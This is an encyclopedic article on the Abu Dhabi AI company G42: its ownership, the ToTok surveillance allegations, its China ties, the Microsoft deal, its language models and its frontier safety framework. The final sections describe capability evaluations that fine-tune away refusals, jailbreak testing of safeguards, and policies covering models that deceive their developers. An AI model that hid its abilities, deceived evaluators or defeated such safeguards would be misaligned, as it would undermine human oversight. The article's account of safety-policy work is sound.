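# G42: the Abu Dhabi AI group, its US chip deals and its safety framework

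## Origins, ownership and early controversies, 2018 to 2022

G42, in full Group 42 Holding Ltd, is an artificial intelligence company founded in 2018 and based in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its subsidiaries build data centres, rent out computing power, develop language models, run clinics, operate satellites and sell data analysis to governments. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao, a former American software executive.

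The company was founded a year after the UAE government set out to make AI a national industry. In October 2017, according to the OECD, the government announced a strategy running to 2031 with eight objectives, including using AI in public services, training local talent, bringing in research, and supplying the data and infrastructure to make the country a test bed. In its *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the government promises to turn the country into a "world leader in AI". The UAE is pursuing AI because it needs an income after oil. American researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the country in late 2024. Their report, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, cites a target from government strategists for AI to produce 20 percent of the country's non-oil GDP by 2031.

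The CSIS researchers call G42 the "national champion", and its businesses cover much of the strategy's list. Khazna, its data centre company, provides infrastructure, Presight sells analytics to public bodies, and Inception does the research. Tahnoun may also have a more personal motive. A foreign official told the CSIS researchers that Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human job before long, and regards this as a revolution in national security as much as in the economy. This account is second-hand, and Tahnoun had said nothing of the kind in public.

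### The chairman and the chief executive

Tahnoun became national security adviser in February 2016, two years before G42 was founded. He also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that G42 helped to found in 2024, and International Holding Company, one of Abu Dhabi's biggest conglomerates. In March 2023 he became a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. Spear's also connects him to Royal Group, a private conglomerate that had more than 60 subsidiaries by 2014, and says he has led First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender, and ADQ, a state fund that Abu Dhabi merged into another in January 2026. TIME values the whole empire at $1.5 trillion.

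Sheikh Tahnoon therefore oversees state money, private money and security work. Whale Hunting's *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon* counts G42 as one of four conglomerates under his oversight and describes them as "affiliated and intermixed". G42's board is similarly mixed and includes the head of Mubadala, another sovereign fund, and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. When G42 wins business from an Abu Dhabi state body, outsiders have little chance of telling whether the decision was commercial or political.

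Xiao was chief technology officer and chief information officer of MicroStrategy, a US maker of business software, according to M42's company profile *Peng Xiao*. He then spent years running Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati security firm DarkMatter (not the Israeli spyware of the same name). DarkMatter had drawn scrutiny abroad for hiring former officers of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and press reports said that the FBI was investigating it for possible cybercrimes. Xiao has since given up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. A CIA operative in Abu Dhabi examined his role at G42, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* summarises.

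### The group and its owners

G42 grew by buying and merging as much as by founding, so several of its companies are older than their present names.

| Company | What it does | How and when it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | AI research, language models and applications | Began as the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; part of Core42 from October 2023, separate again since 2024 |
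| Core42 | Cloud services and computing | October 2023, from G42 Cloud, Injazat and Inception |
| Khazna | Data centres | Bought from Mubadala in November 2020, with three sites and 40 megawatts |
| Presight | Data analytics for governments and companies | 2020; on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since March 2023 |
| M42 | Hospitals, clinics, diagnostics and genomics | April 2023, from G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health |
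| Space42 | Satellites and mapping | October 2024, from Bayanat and Yahsat |

Although G42 is known as an AI company, most people on the group's payroll probably work in health care. G42 had about 25,000 employees in 2024, while its health care company, M42, has grown to more than 20,000 employees and over 480 clinics in 26 countries. The two counts may differ in date or method.

Some of G42's shareholders are publicly known, but the company has not published how much each one owns. Tahnoun is reportedly the controlling shareholder. The size of his stake matters because a majority holding would give the national security adviser control of the company, rather than a say as one investor among several. In 2020 Mubadala transferred Khazna and the technology firm Injazat to G42 and took shares in the group, which Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, described as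 a minority stake. The American private equity firm Silver Lake reportedly invested about $800 million in April 2021, also for a minority stake, and Microsoft invested in 2024. Valecha (2026), in *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*, relayed a report that G42 was considering outside investors, though he judged the plans to be at an early stage.

### ToTok

G42's first public controversy came in its second year, over ToTok, a free phone app for messages, voice and video calls. The UAE has long blocked internet calls on WhatsApp, Skype and similar services, and iPhones sold there come without FaceTime. Most residents are foreigners with family abroad, and ToTok let them make calls that were unavailable on the better-known apps. The telecoms regulator quickly approved it, state-linked media promoted it, and millions of people downloaded it within months.

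On 22 December 2019 the New York Times reported that ToTok was a spying tool, citing American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. The officials said that the Emirati government used the app to try to follow its users' conversations, movements and relationships. By the next day Apple and Google had removed ToTok from their stores. Neither company's statement confirmed the spying. An Apple spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company was investigating, and a Google spokesperson said that Google acts when it finds a violation of its policies.

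The newspaper had also asked Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker who runs a security non-profit, for technical help. In *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business*, Wardle (2019) describes installing ToTok on a jailbroken iPhone (one with Apple's restrictions removed), routing its traffic through a proxy on another machine, and disabling the check that would normally make the app reject such interception. He could then read most of what the app sent.

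ToTok tried to upload a user's entire address book if granted access to contacts, and sent the user's exact coordinates to a weather service if granted access to location. It encrypted and compressed pictures before uploading them, but Wardle could not establish whether the encryption was end-to-end, which would prevent the operator from reading messages. Much of the code came from an existing calling app, YeeCall. Wardle found no malware, back door or exploit of the phone's software.

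Wardle's finding that the app was ordinary does less to clear it than it seems to. He examined the app on the phone, in what he called a triage, and had no time for a full study of the code. Surveillance through an app like this would happen on the operator's servers, which he could not inspect. If the intelligence claim was true, he said, the app's ordinariness was "the genius of the whole mass surveillance operation". Bill Marczak, who studies state spyware at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told the Associated Press that people were installing the spyware themselves.

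Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* used company records to link ToTok to G42. ToTok and Breej Holding, its publisher on Apple's store, had both registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a free zone with a public online database. Both entries disappeared after the spying suspicions emerged. They reappeared when an AP reporter asked about them, and a spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem. The restored records listed Group 42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder.

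Marczak linked the companies' directors to Tahnoun. He identified G42's only listed director, Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, as the public relations manager of Tahnoun's office. The sole director of Breej, Hassan al-Rumaithi, was Tahnoun's adopted son. The only director of a third company, ToTok Technology, was an executive of Tahnoun's Royal Group. Marczak said on the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life that he had recognised al-Rumaithi by matching the birthday on a voter registration record to that of a martial arts fighter whom news articles described as the sheikh's adopted son. He also said that the developers had first called the app "Group 42 IM".

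Everyone involved denied wrongdoing. Giacomo Ziani, ToTok's Italian co-founder, said in a video reported by Input, "We are not linked to any government". He told the Associated Press that the app collected no conversation data and that he knew nothing of its backers' ties to Emirati intelligence. He also mentioned a second substantial investor, whom he would not name and who did not appear in the register. In his defence he quoted Wardle's finding that the app "simply does what it claims to do", but left out the next sentence, which was about mass surveillance. Emirati authorities said that they prohibit unlawful interception. G42 said that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever" and did not answer further questions. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from DarkMatter* (2020), DarkMatter denied any part in developing or distributing the app.

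The shareholding and directorships are matters of record, but the directors' identities rest on Marczak's detailed research, which nobody in these exchanges rebutted. The central charge, that Emirati intelligence collected and used ToTok's data, rests on unnamed officials and an assessment that outsiders could not read. The ownership makes the charge more believable, as does Marczak's account of leaked files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware seller, which he said showed an entity under Tahnoun buying licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. But none of this is direct evidence of what happened on ToTok's servers, and no public document shows G42 staff passing on users' data. Some later accounts go further than the evidence. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats' staff, says that Xiao "previously ran" the app, but the registry only ties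 ToTok to the company he headed.

The career of G42's chief executive makes the company's denial about DarkMatter harder to accept as worded, though G42 may have meant only that neither firm owned the other. Marczak says the authorities broke DarkMatter up after a Reuters exposé and sent its units to various companies, with one apparently going to G42. The CSIS researchers go further, writing that G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter when the firm was dissolved after a 2019 scandal. Yet DarkMatter was still answering letters in February 2020, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that another company, Digital14, took it over in 2021. A piecemeal break-up in which G42 got some of the people and Digital14 got the remaining firm would fit all of these accounts, but it would not mean that DarkMatter became G42.

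Ziani had wanted ToTok to become an Emirati version of WeChat, the Chinese app that combines messaging with payments, and G42 appeared to have filed papers for a payment company. In December 2022, after the ToTok scandal, G42 led a $500 million investment in Astra Tech, a Dubai firm with much the same plan. Astra Tech later bought the calling app botim.

### The pandemic and genetic data

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, G42 went into health care with two Chinese partners, and the argument about its use of personal data shifted from phone data to health data. In June 2020 it joined Sinopharm, a state-owned drug maker, to run clinical trials of a vaccine, and in March 2021 the two agreed to produce it in Abu Dhabi. G42 worked on testing with BGI, a genomics company formerly called the Beijing Genomics Institute. In July 2020 it also signed a pandemic research agreement with two Israeli defence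 companies, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, weeks before the UAE and Israel announced that they would establish relations.

The BGI work reached the United States when G42 helped supply the Chinese company's test kits to Nevada. Some American officials objected because they worried that patients' genetic data could end up with BGI, which the US government has since blacklisted. A swab for a virus test also picks up the patient's own cells, so a laboratory that receives it could, in principle, sequence the person's DNA. Genetic data identifies someone for life and reveals a good deal about relatives who never took a test.

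This was a fear about what the companies could do. Four years later, Fortune (2024) still described it as a possibility, reporting claims that G42 "could have gathered" genetic material. Whether the risk was real in Nevada would depend on where the swabs went and who kept them. If a local laboratory used the kits and threw them away, no DNA from them would go to Abu Dhabi or China.

The question was less hypothetical in the UAE, where G42 worked with BGI on a programme designed to collect DNA. The Emirati Genome Programme aims to build a genetic dataset on the scale of the whole population. Doctors can use such a dataset to find inherited diseases and to choose drugs that suit a patient's genes, but it is also among the most sensitive data a state can hold on its citizens. In October 2022 G42 and Mubadala announced that they would merge their health businesses. The new company, M42, opened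 in April 2023 with hospitals, clinics and the testing company Biogenix Labs. Xiao chairs its board. The genomic work is therefore part of a company that also treats patients and belongs to a group whose chairman runs national security. That is a reason to ask who may query the data and under what law, but it is not evidence that anyone has misused them.

### Presight

Presight, the group's analytics company, works closest to the state. Its main product, the Transformative Analytics Quotient or TAQ, combines large datasets and makes predictions from them for public bodies and companies. TIME described G42's businesses as ranging from biotechnology to surveillance, and Presight's work is at the surveillance end of that range. Presight describes its work in milder terms. Under a six-year, $190 million contract from February 2025 with Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, it is building a "smart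 city" system whose stated uses are traffic management, public safety and public services. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a network that detects a traffic jam or a wanted car can also track a dissident's car. How it is used depends on the government operating it. The Associated Press noted during the ToTok affair that the UAE government already conducted mass surveillance and had faced international criticism for targeting activists and journalists.

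Presight sold shares to the public in March 2023 and raised about $496 million. G42 kept control and has also sold Presight shares to institutional investors. It named First Abu Dhabi Bank, which Tahnoun once led, as one of the two coordinators of that sale. As a listed company, Presight must publish accounts, so outsiders can follow the finances of the surveillance business more closely than those of its parent.

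## The break with China and the Microsoft investment, 2023 to January 2025

By 2023 G42 needed American chips more than its Chinese partners. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. To ship them to a particular buyer in Abu Dhabi, an American exporter needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. In October 2023 BIS extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips, which had mainly covered China, to dozens of other countries, including the UAE.

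This gave American officials leverage even without proof of wrongdoing, because they could delay a decision on an application. They could also make the more serious threat of adding G42 to the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of organisations that American companies may not supply without authorisation. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment G42 used, was already on it.

### The allegations about China

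In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, raised G42's Chinese ties with Tahnoun, his Emirati counterpart, at the White House. Mazzetti and Wong (2023) revealed the meeting and months of similar pressure that November in the New York Times article *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China*. The CIA's director and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had discussed G42 on visits to the UAE. American officials told the Emiratis to choose between the United States and China on sensitive technology, and raised the possibility of sanctioning G42.

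The officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese state, and that genetic data could reach them through its dealings with firms such as BGI. They said Huawei and other Chinese companies had helped build G42's "stack", the infrastructure underneath its services. The newspaper reported that Presight sold police forces software nearly identical to products popular with the Chinese police. It also made the new claim that, according to a 2019 American intelligence assessment, data from the ToTok app was stored by Pax AI, a company Xiao ran. That would connect Xiao to the data itself, but the assessment is secret.

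G42 largely conceded the point about hardware. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the New York Times that G42 was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", and had begun talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about a replacement. The company did not answer questions about particular Chinese partners. In public comments on the article, Xiao said he had not finished reading it (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

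On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Raimondo that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked her to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. The 13 included Presight, Inception and five companies with DarkMatter in their names.

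Gallagher's evidence was uneven. His most serious charge, that Xiao's network of companies materially supported China's military, relied on documents he did not identify. Elsewhere he argued by association. He noted, for example, that G42 had a research agreement with Petuum, an American AI company in which the Chinese company Tencent had invested, and that Tencent ran laboratories with Huawei. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses a Chinese scientist with links to G42 of stealing American research, but in the letter itself Gallagher wrote only that the man had worked on Pentagon-funded research while taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

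Xiao's own business record is better documented. Pegasus, the DarkMatter subsidiary he once ran, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015, and The Wire China found him listed as the Beijing subsidiary's executive director. Two years later, Pegasus agreed with Huawei to develop surveillance technology for police forces. Both events came before G42 existed, so they are better evidence of its chief executive's connections than of the company's conduct.

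G42 "categorically" denied the allegations. In a statement quoted in AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), it called partnerships with Chinese companies standard industry practice and said that since 2022 its strategy had been not to engage with them on advanced technology. Its purchase of more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fits that account poorly, though the company could reply that a small shareholding is not a technology partnership. The deal became public in March 2023 through Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) and other outlets. BIS never put G42 on the Entity List.

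The most serious allegation became public only in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on American intelligence from 2022. According to Middle East Eye's summary, sources told the newspaper that G42 had given technology to Huawei, including software to optimise missile flight, and that China used it to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use. Senate Banking Democrats describe the technology as American, while Middle East Eye calls it G42's. US export controls generally apply to American technology, so if the technology was G42's own, the company could have helped Huawei without breaking them. If the intelligence was sound, it would explain why officials pressed so hard in 2023 while giving so few reasons in public.

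### The divestment

Xiao announced the break in December 2023, telling the Financial Times that G42 would switch to American hardware because it "cannot work with both sides", a remark that Fortune (2023) also reported. In February 2024 G42's investment arm, 42XFund, told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China" (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, 2024). Two people with knowledge of the matter said that this included the ByteDance shares. The fund had also joined a $300 million funding round in March 2023 for JD Industrials, part of the Chinese retailer JD.com.

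Gallagher said he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure to China (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024). Outsiders could not check the size of the reduction because the fund did not publish its holdings, would not discuss individual sales and did not answer when asked how much it had invested in China.

In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund and that the fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belongs to Tahnoun's International Holding Company. His Royal Group owns most of that company and is also G42's parent. The report is hard to reconcile with the fund's claim to have divested. G42 may have given up the fund while the fund kept its shares, or the fund may have sold only some of its stakes. Neither the fund nor Lunate explained the discrepancy.

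Critics had good grounds to call the divestment a reshuffle, because Tahnoun could still profit from the Chinese holdings and still oversaw both the company that gave them up and the one that took them on. But the shares were never the most likely way for technology to leak. At ByteDance's valuation of $220 billion, a $100 million stake is about 0.05% of the company, too little for any say in how it is run, and owning stock does not transfer chips. Equipment, engineers and joint projects carried more risk, and moving a fund did nothing to reduce it. It is also unclear whether G42 broke the promises it made to Washington in 2023, because they are secret.

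The removal of Huawei equipment mattered more for security, but it is no easier to verify. American officials told the New York Times in April 2024 that G42 had agreed to remove the equipment, and neither G42 nor the US government has published an inspection report. The Washington Institute, a think tank, welcomed the divestment but noted that G42 was not the UAE's only channel for working with China on advanced technology.

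### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake of undisclosed size. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. According to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024), Microsoft could expect to get much of its investment back through G42's payments for Azure.

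The Biden administration wanted the deal and did much to arrange it. Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security terms for this and other partnerships. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the partnership a positive development because it offered an alternative to Huawei.

Microsoft and G42 wrote their security terms into an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They consulted both governments, and each company gave assurances to its own, but the US and the UAE signed no accord with each other. The companies have not published the text. Outsiders know about it mainly from interviews, particularly those behind The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*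 and *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

Microsoft would control the chips at first. G42 would use computing power in a Microsoft data centre in the UAE and could sell Microsoft services that ran on it. Microsoft still needed an export licence to bring in the chips. Raimondo stressed that the agreement did not authorise any transfer of chips or AI models to G42. Such transfers could come in a second phase, which the companies had not yet negotiated and the Commerce Department would have to approve.

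G42 also had to establish who was using Microsoft's technology, keep Chinese firms from training AI models with it, and ask permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or armed forces. It could not use the technology for surveillance. Microsoft could audit G42's use, impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize assets in many countries without going through an Emirati court.

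Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, posed a harder problem. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and a computer cannot keep them encrypted while it runs the model. Smith said in May 2024 that promising technical solutions were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted access. No American regulation then restricted the export of AI models, so a contract would have been the main legal protection.

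The controls were serious, but Microsoft was to enforce them on a customer that it partly owned. It had strong reason to prevent a major leak, which could have jeopardised future licences, but less reason to report a minor breach. A US review board had also sharply criticised Microsoft's own security over a Chinese hack. The surveillance ban applied only to Microsoft's technology, which apparently left Presight free to do the same work with other software.

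In July 2024 the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China asked national security adviser Jake Sullivan for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the second phase of the Microsoft deal began (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were evading sanctions, but did not name those entities. Microsoft responded that US national security would remain a priority (Alper and Bing, 2024).

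According to one source in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the government approved a chip licence that September for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Entity List, and staff of any organisation headquartered in China. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. These terms overlapped with the private agreement, but breaking them would violate a US export licence as well as a contract.

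### The data centre in Kenya

Microsoft and G42 planned to work together to bring AI to markets that would be harder for either to reach alone. Their first big project was a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley, which President William Ruto announced on a visit to Washington in May 2024. G42 was to lead construction. The site was to start serving governments and businesses within about two years and eventually grow to 1 gigawatt.

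The Kenyan data centre has not been built. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft wanted Kenya to guarantee annual payments for capacity and that the government did not agree. Ruto blamed the power supply, saying that Kenya would have to switch off half the country to run the centre. His explanation is plausible for the full gigawatt, since Kenya's peak demand is only a little over 2 gigawatts, but a smaller first phase would have needed far less. Power and payment were probably both obstacles. In May 2026, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) judged the project unlikely to go ahead, although a Kenyan official quoted by PC Gamer insisted that it was "not failed or withdrawn". In September, Whitehead (2026) still called it stalled in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

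### Cerebras

G42 and Cerebras, a Californian chip designer that competes with Nvidia, depended on each other. In July 2023 the two companies announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine supercomputers, beginning with a machine in California worth about $100 million. G42 used Cerebras systems in American data centres to train Jais, its Arabic-English language model. Because those machines stayed in the US, they needed no export licence, so G42 could keep training models while its chip applications were pending in Washington.

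Cerebras depended on G42 for most of its revenue, 83 percent in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the prospectus it filed in September 2024 ahead of a planned stock market listing. By blacklisting G42, Washington could have crippled an American chip company that also held contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Energy. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2023 that no American official had raised concerns about G42 with his company.

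The concerns affected Cerebras when G42 sought to buy more of its shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the purchase, and its review helped delay the company's listing. Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the purchase. By 2026, according to Senate Banking Democrats, Cerebras was hiring engineers in the UAE and planning a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi.

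### The joint statement and the AI Diffusion Rule

The US and UAE governments had no agreement on AI when Microsoft made its investment. In September 2024, President Biden received the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, in Washington, and the two governments issued a joint statement of principles on AI, with a more detailed memorandum to follow. CSIS describes this as a bilateral AI cooperation agreement, but it gave G42 no right to any chips.

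In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have replaced case-by-case bargaining with worldwide limits. The US and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other "countries of concern" could buy none. The UAE was in a middle group of countries, each with a standard cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027 combined. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had installed about 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis in 2024.

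Companies could get allowances outside the national cap if BIS approved their security. An approved company with headquarters in the US or a close ally could place up to 7 percent of its total computing power in any one capped country. An approved company based elsewhere, as G42 was, could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Without approval, G42 would have had to compete with every other Emirati buyer for chips under the national cap of 50,000.

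The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, so Microsoft would have needed more than a contract to send them to G42. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. If it had, G42 could have rented computing power from Microsoft, within Microsoft's 7 percent limit, to avoid the national cap without getting its own approval.

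## Language models and the safety framework, 2023 to 2026

G42 builds language models mainly for languages that the big American developers have served poorly, above all Arabic. Anyone can download most of these models. In February 2025, G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets rules for testing its most capable models and responding if one becomes dangerous. How much the rules cover depends on how capable the models are and, because G42 makes nearly all of them with partners, on who counts as their developer.

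### Jais and its relatives

Jais, G42's best-known model, came out in August 2023 with 13 billion parameters. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The paper's team came from Inception, Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi.

The team trained Jais on about 116 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic and more than twice as much English and computer code. There was too little good Arabic text to train a model of that size on Arabic alone, and the team expected much of what the model learned from English to carry over to Arabic. At release, Jais beat other open models in Arabic and was competitive in English with open models of its size. That was a good result for 2023, but models have improved so much since that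 the original Jais is now mostly of historical interest.

Its successor is much larger, with 70 billion parameters. *Jais 2* (2026) describes this model, which the same three organisations trained from scratch, and a smaller one with 8 billion. The large model scores highest among the open models compared on two Arabic rankings, OALL2 and AraGen. AraGen is not fully independent, because G42 launched it and devised its scoring method, which rates answers on six qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. *Jais 2* compares the model with other open models and calls its English results competitive, but those results do not show that it is close to the strongest American systems.

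| Model | Main use | Makers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | Arabic and English | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | From scratch, 13 billion parameters |
| Nanda | Hindi and English | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Meta's Llama 3, extended to 10 billion parameters |
| Sherkala | Kazakh | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Meta's Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| K2 Think | Mathematics and other reasoning | MBZUAI and G42 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters |
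| Jais 2 | Arabic and English | MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras | From scratch, 70 billion parameters |

Nanda, Sherkala and K2 Think are adaptations of models that other companies had already trained. Training an existing model further costs far less than training one from scratch, but most of the adapted model's general ability, including any dangerous ability, comes from the original company's work.

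K2 Think, released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen model, which also complicates the story of G42's break with China. Using Qwen broke no publicly known promise. Alibaba lets anyone download the model, and running a copy sends nothing back to the company. But the choice suggests that replacing Chinese hardware was easier than doing without Chinese research.

The UAE's other well-known models, the Falcon series, come from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. G42's safety rules do not apply to them.

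G42 also sells models and computing to other states. It offers "digital embassies", data centres in one country that hold another state's data under that state's own laws. It has announced supercomputers in Italy, with the Italian company iGenius, and in India, with Cerebras, and has pursued deals in France and Greece. Its language models probably help with such sales. Sherkala, for example, works in Kazakh, and Presight has its smart city contract in Kazakhstan's capital. These announcements are only signed statements of intent, and the data centre announced for Kenya has not been built.

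### What the framework requires

The framework follows a promise G42 made in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. As quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the commitments require the companies that signed, eventually twenty in all, to assess risks before deployment and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies also promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which also signed, has not published a framework.

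G42 published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, days before presenting it at a summit in Paris. It wrote the framework with help from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for risks, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' AI risk management.

The framework sets capability thresholds in two areas. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces them:

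- **Biological threats:** the model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help to design new weapons that are substantially more damaging.
- **Offensive cybersecurity:** the model could automate powerful cyberattacks, against secured or unsecured targets, in a way that could cause critical damage.

The list omits some risks that other companies' policies cover. Microsoft's includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and models that can automate AI research, and Google DeepMind's includes models that might deceive their developers. G42's online summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". Yet eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) said the framework also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". METR's extracts and table show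 no such threshold. G42 may have added one without announcing it, but it seems more likely that the transparency report overstated what the framework covers.

G42 first runs a model on public and in-house benchmarks relevant to the danger. If the model scores lower on the public ones than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs a deeper evaluation. Its testers must then try to draw out the model's full ability with careful prompts, further training and software tools, so that they do not mistake a refusal for an inability. They "may" also test a model in its main language, such as Arabic or Hindi.

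The shortcut makes sense for a company whose models are weaker than its rivals', because it avoids expensive tests that would almost certainly find nothing. But it depends on having a suitable model to compare with, and the best models are becoming less suitable. By February 2025 OpenAI had judged that one of its systems, before safeguards, was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so scoring below that system is little evidence that a model is safe.

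G42 sets no fixed timetable for evaluating its models. It promises evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle", whereas Microsoft promises at least an initial assessment every six months and Naver, a South Korean company, aims for quarterly checks. METR groups G42 with companies that had not yet trained frontier models and planned intensive tests only once they came close to doing so.

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 must meet a deployment standard, which concerns misuse by customers, and a security standard, which concerns theft. Each standard has four levels.

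| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
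| 4 | Resists concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | Resists concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights |

The top two security levels, 3 and 4, are worded almost identically, but level 3 protects more because it includes algorithmic secrets. G42 may have meant level 4 to be stricter, but the standard does not specify how.

G42 has also not yet decided what would require levels 3 and 4. It says it will write a more advanced threshold, requiring level 3 for example, once a model reaches an existing one. The two existing thresholds therefore apparently require level 2.

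If G42 cannot reach the deployment level that a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. This duty to pause is in firmer language than many companies use. The deployment rule is weaker than the Seoul promise, because "restricted" could mean selling the model to a few trusted customers, whereas the Seoul text rules out deployment altogether if the risk stays too high.

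### A model that crosses the line

Suppose G42 trains a future Jais with much stronger scientific knowledge. It scores higher on a public biology benchmark than any outside model that evaluators have cleared, so the shortcut does not apply. G42's testers fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, give it software tools, and find that it could guide a person with introductory knowledge of biology through making a weapon, which means it has reached the biological threshold.

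G42 would now have to reach level 2 on both scales. For deployment, it would add real-time monitoring, filters on users' prompts and detection of unusual behaviour, then check that a determined user could not get past these safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). If one could, G42 would have to restrict access. For security, it would add access controls and run simulated attacks. If the weights were still too easy to steal, it would have to stop improving the model. It would also have to define the next threshold.

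Level 2 security would rule out the way G42 has released Jais so far, because published weights can't be kept from criminals and filters on a company's own servers don't affect copies running elsewhere. G42 itself runs the tests for dangerous abilities, and finding one would mean giving up open release, which is much of what makes these models attractive to universities and foreign governments.

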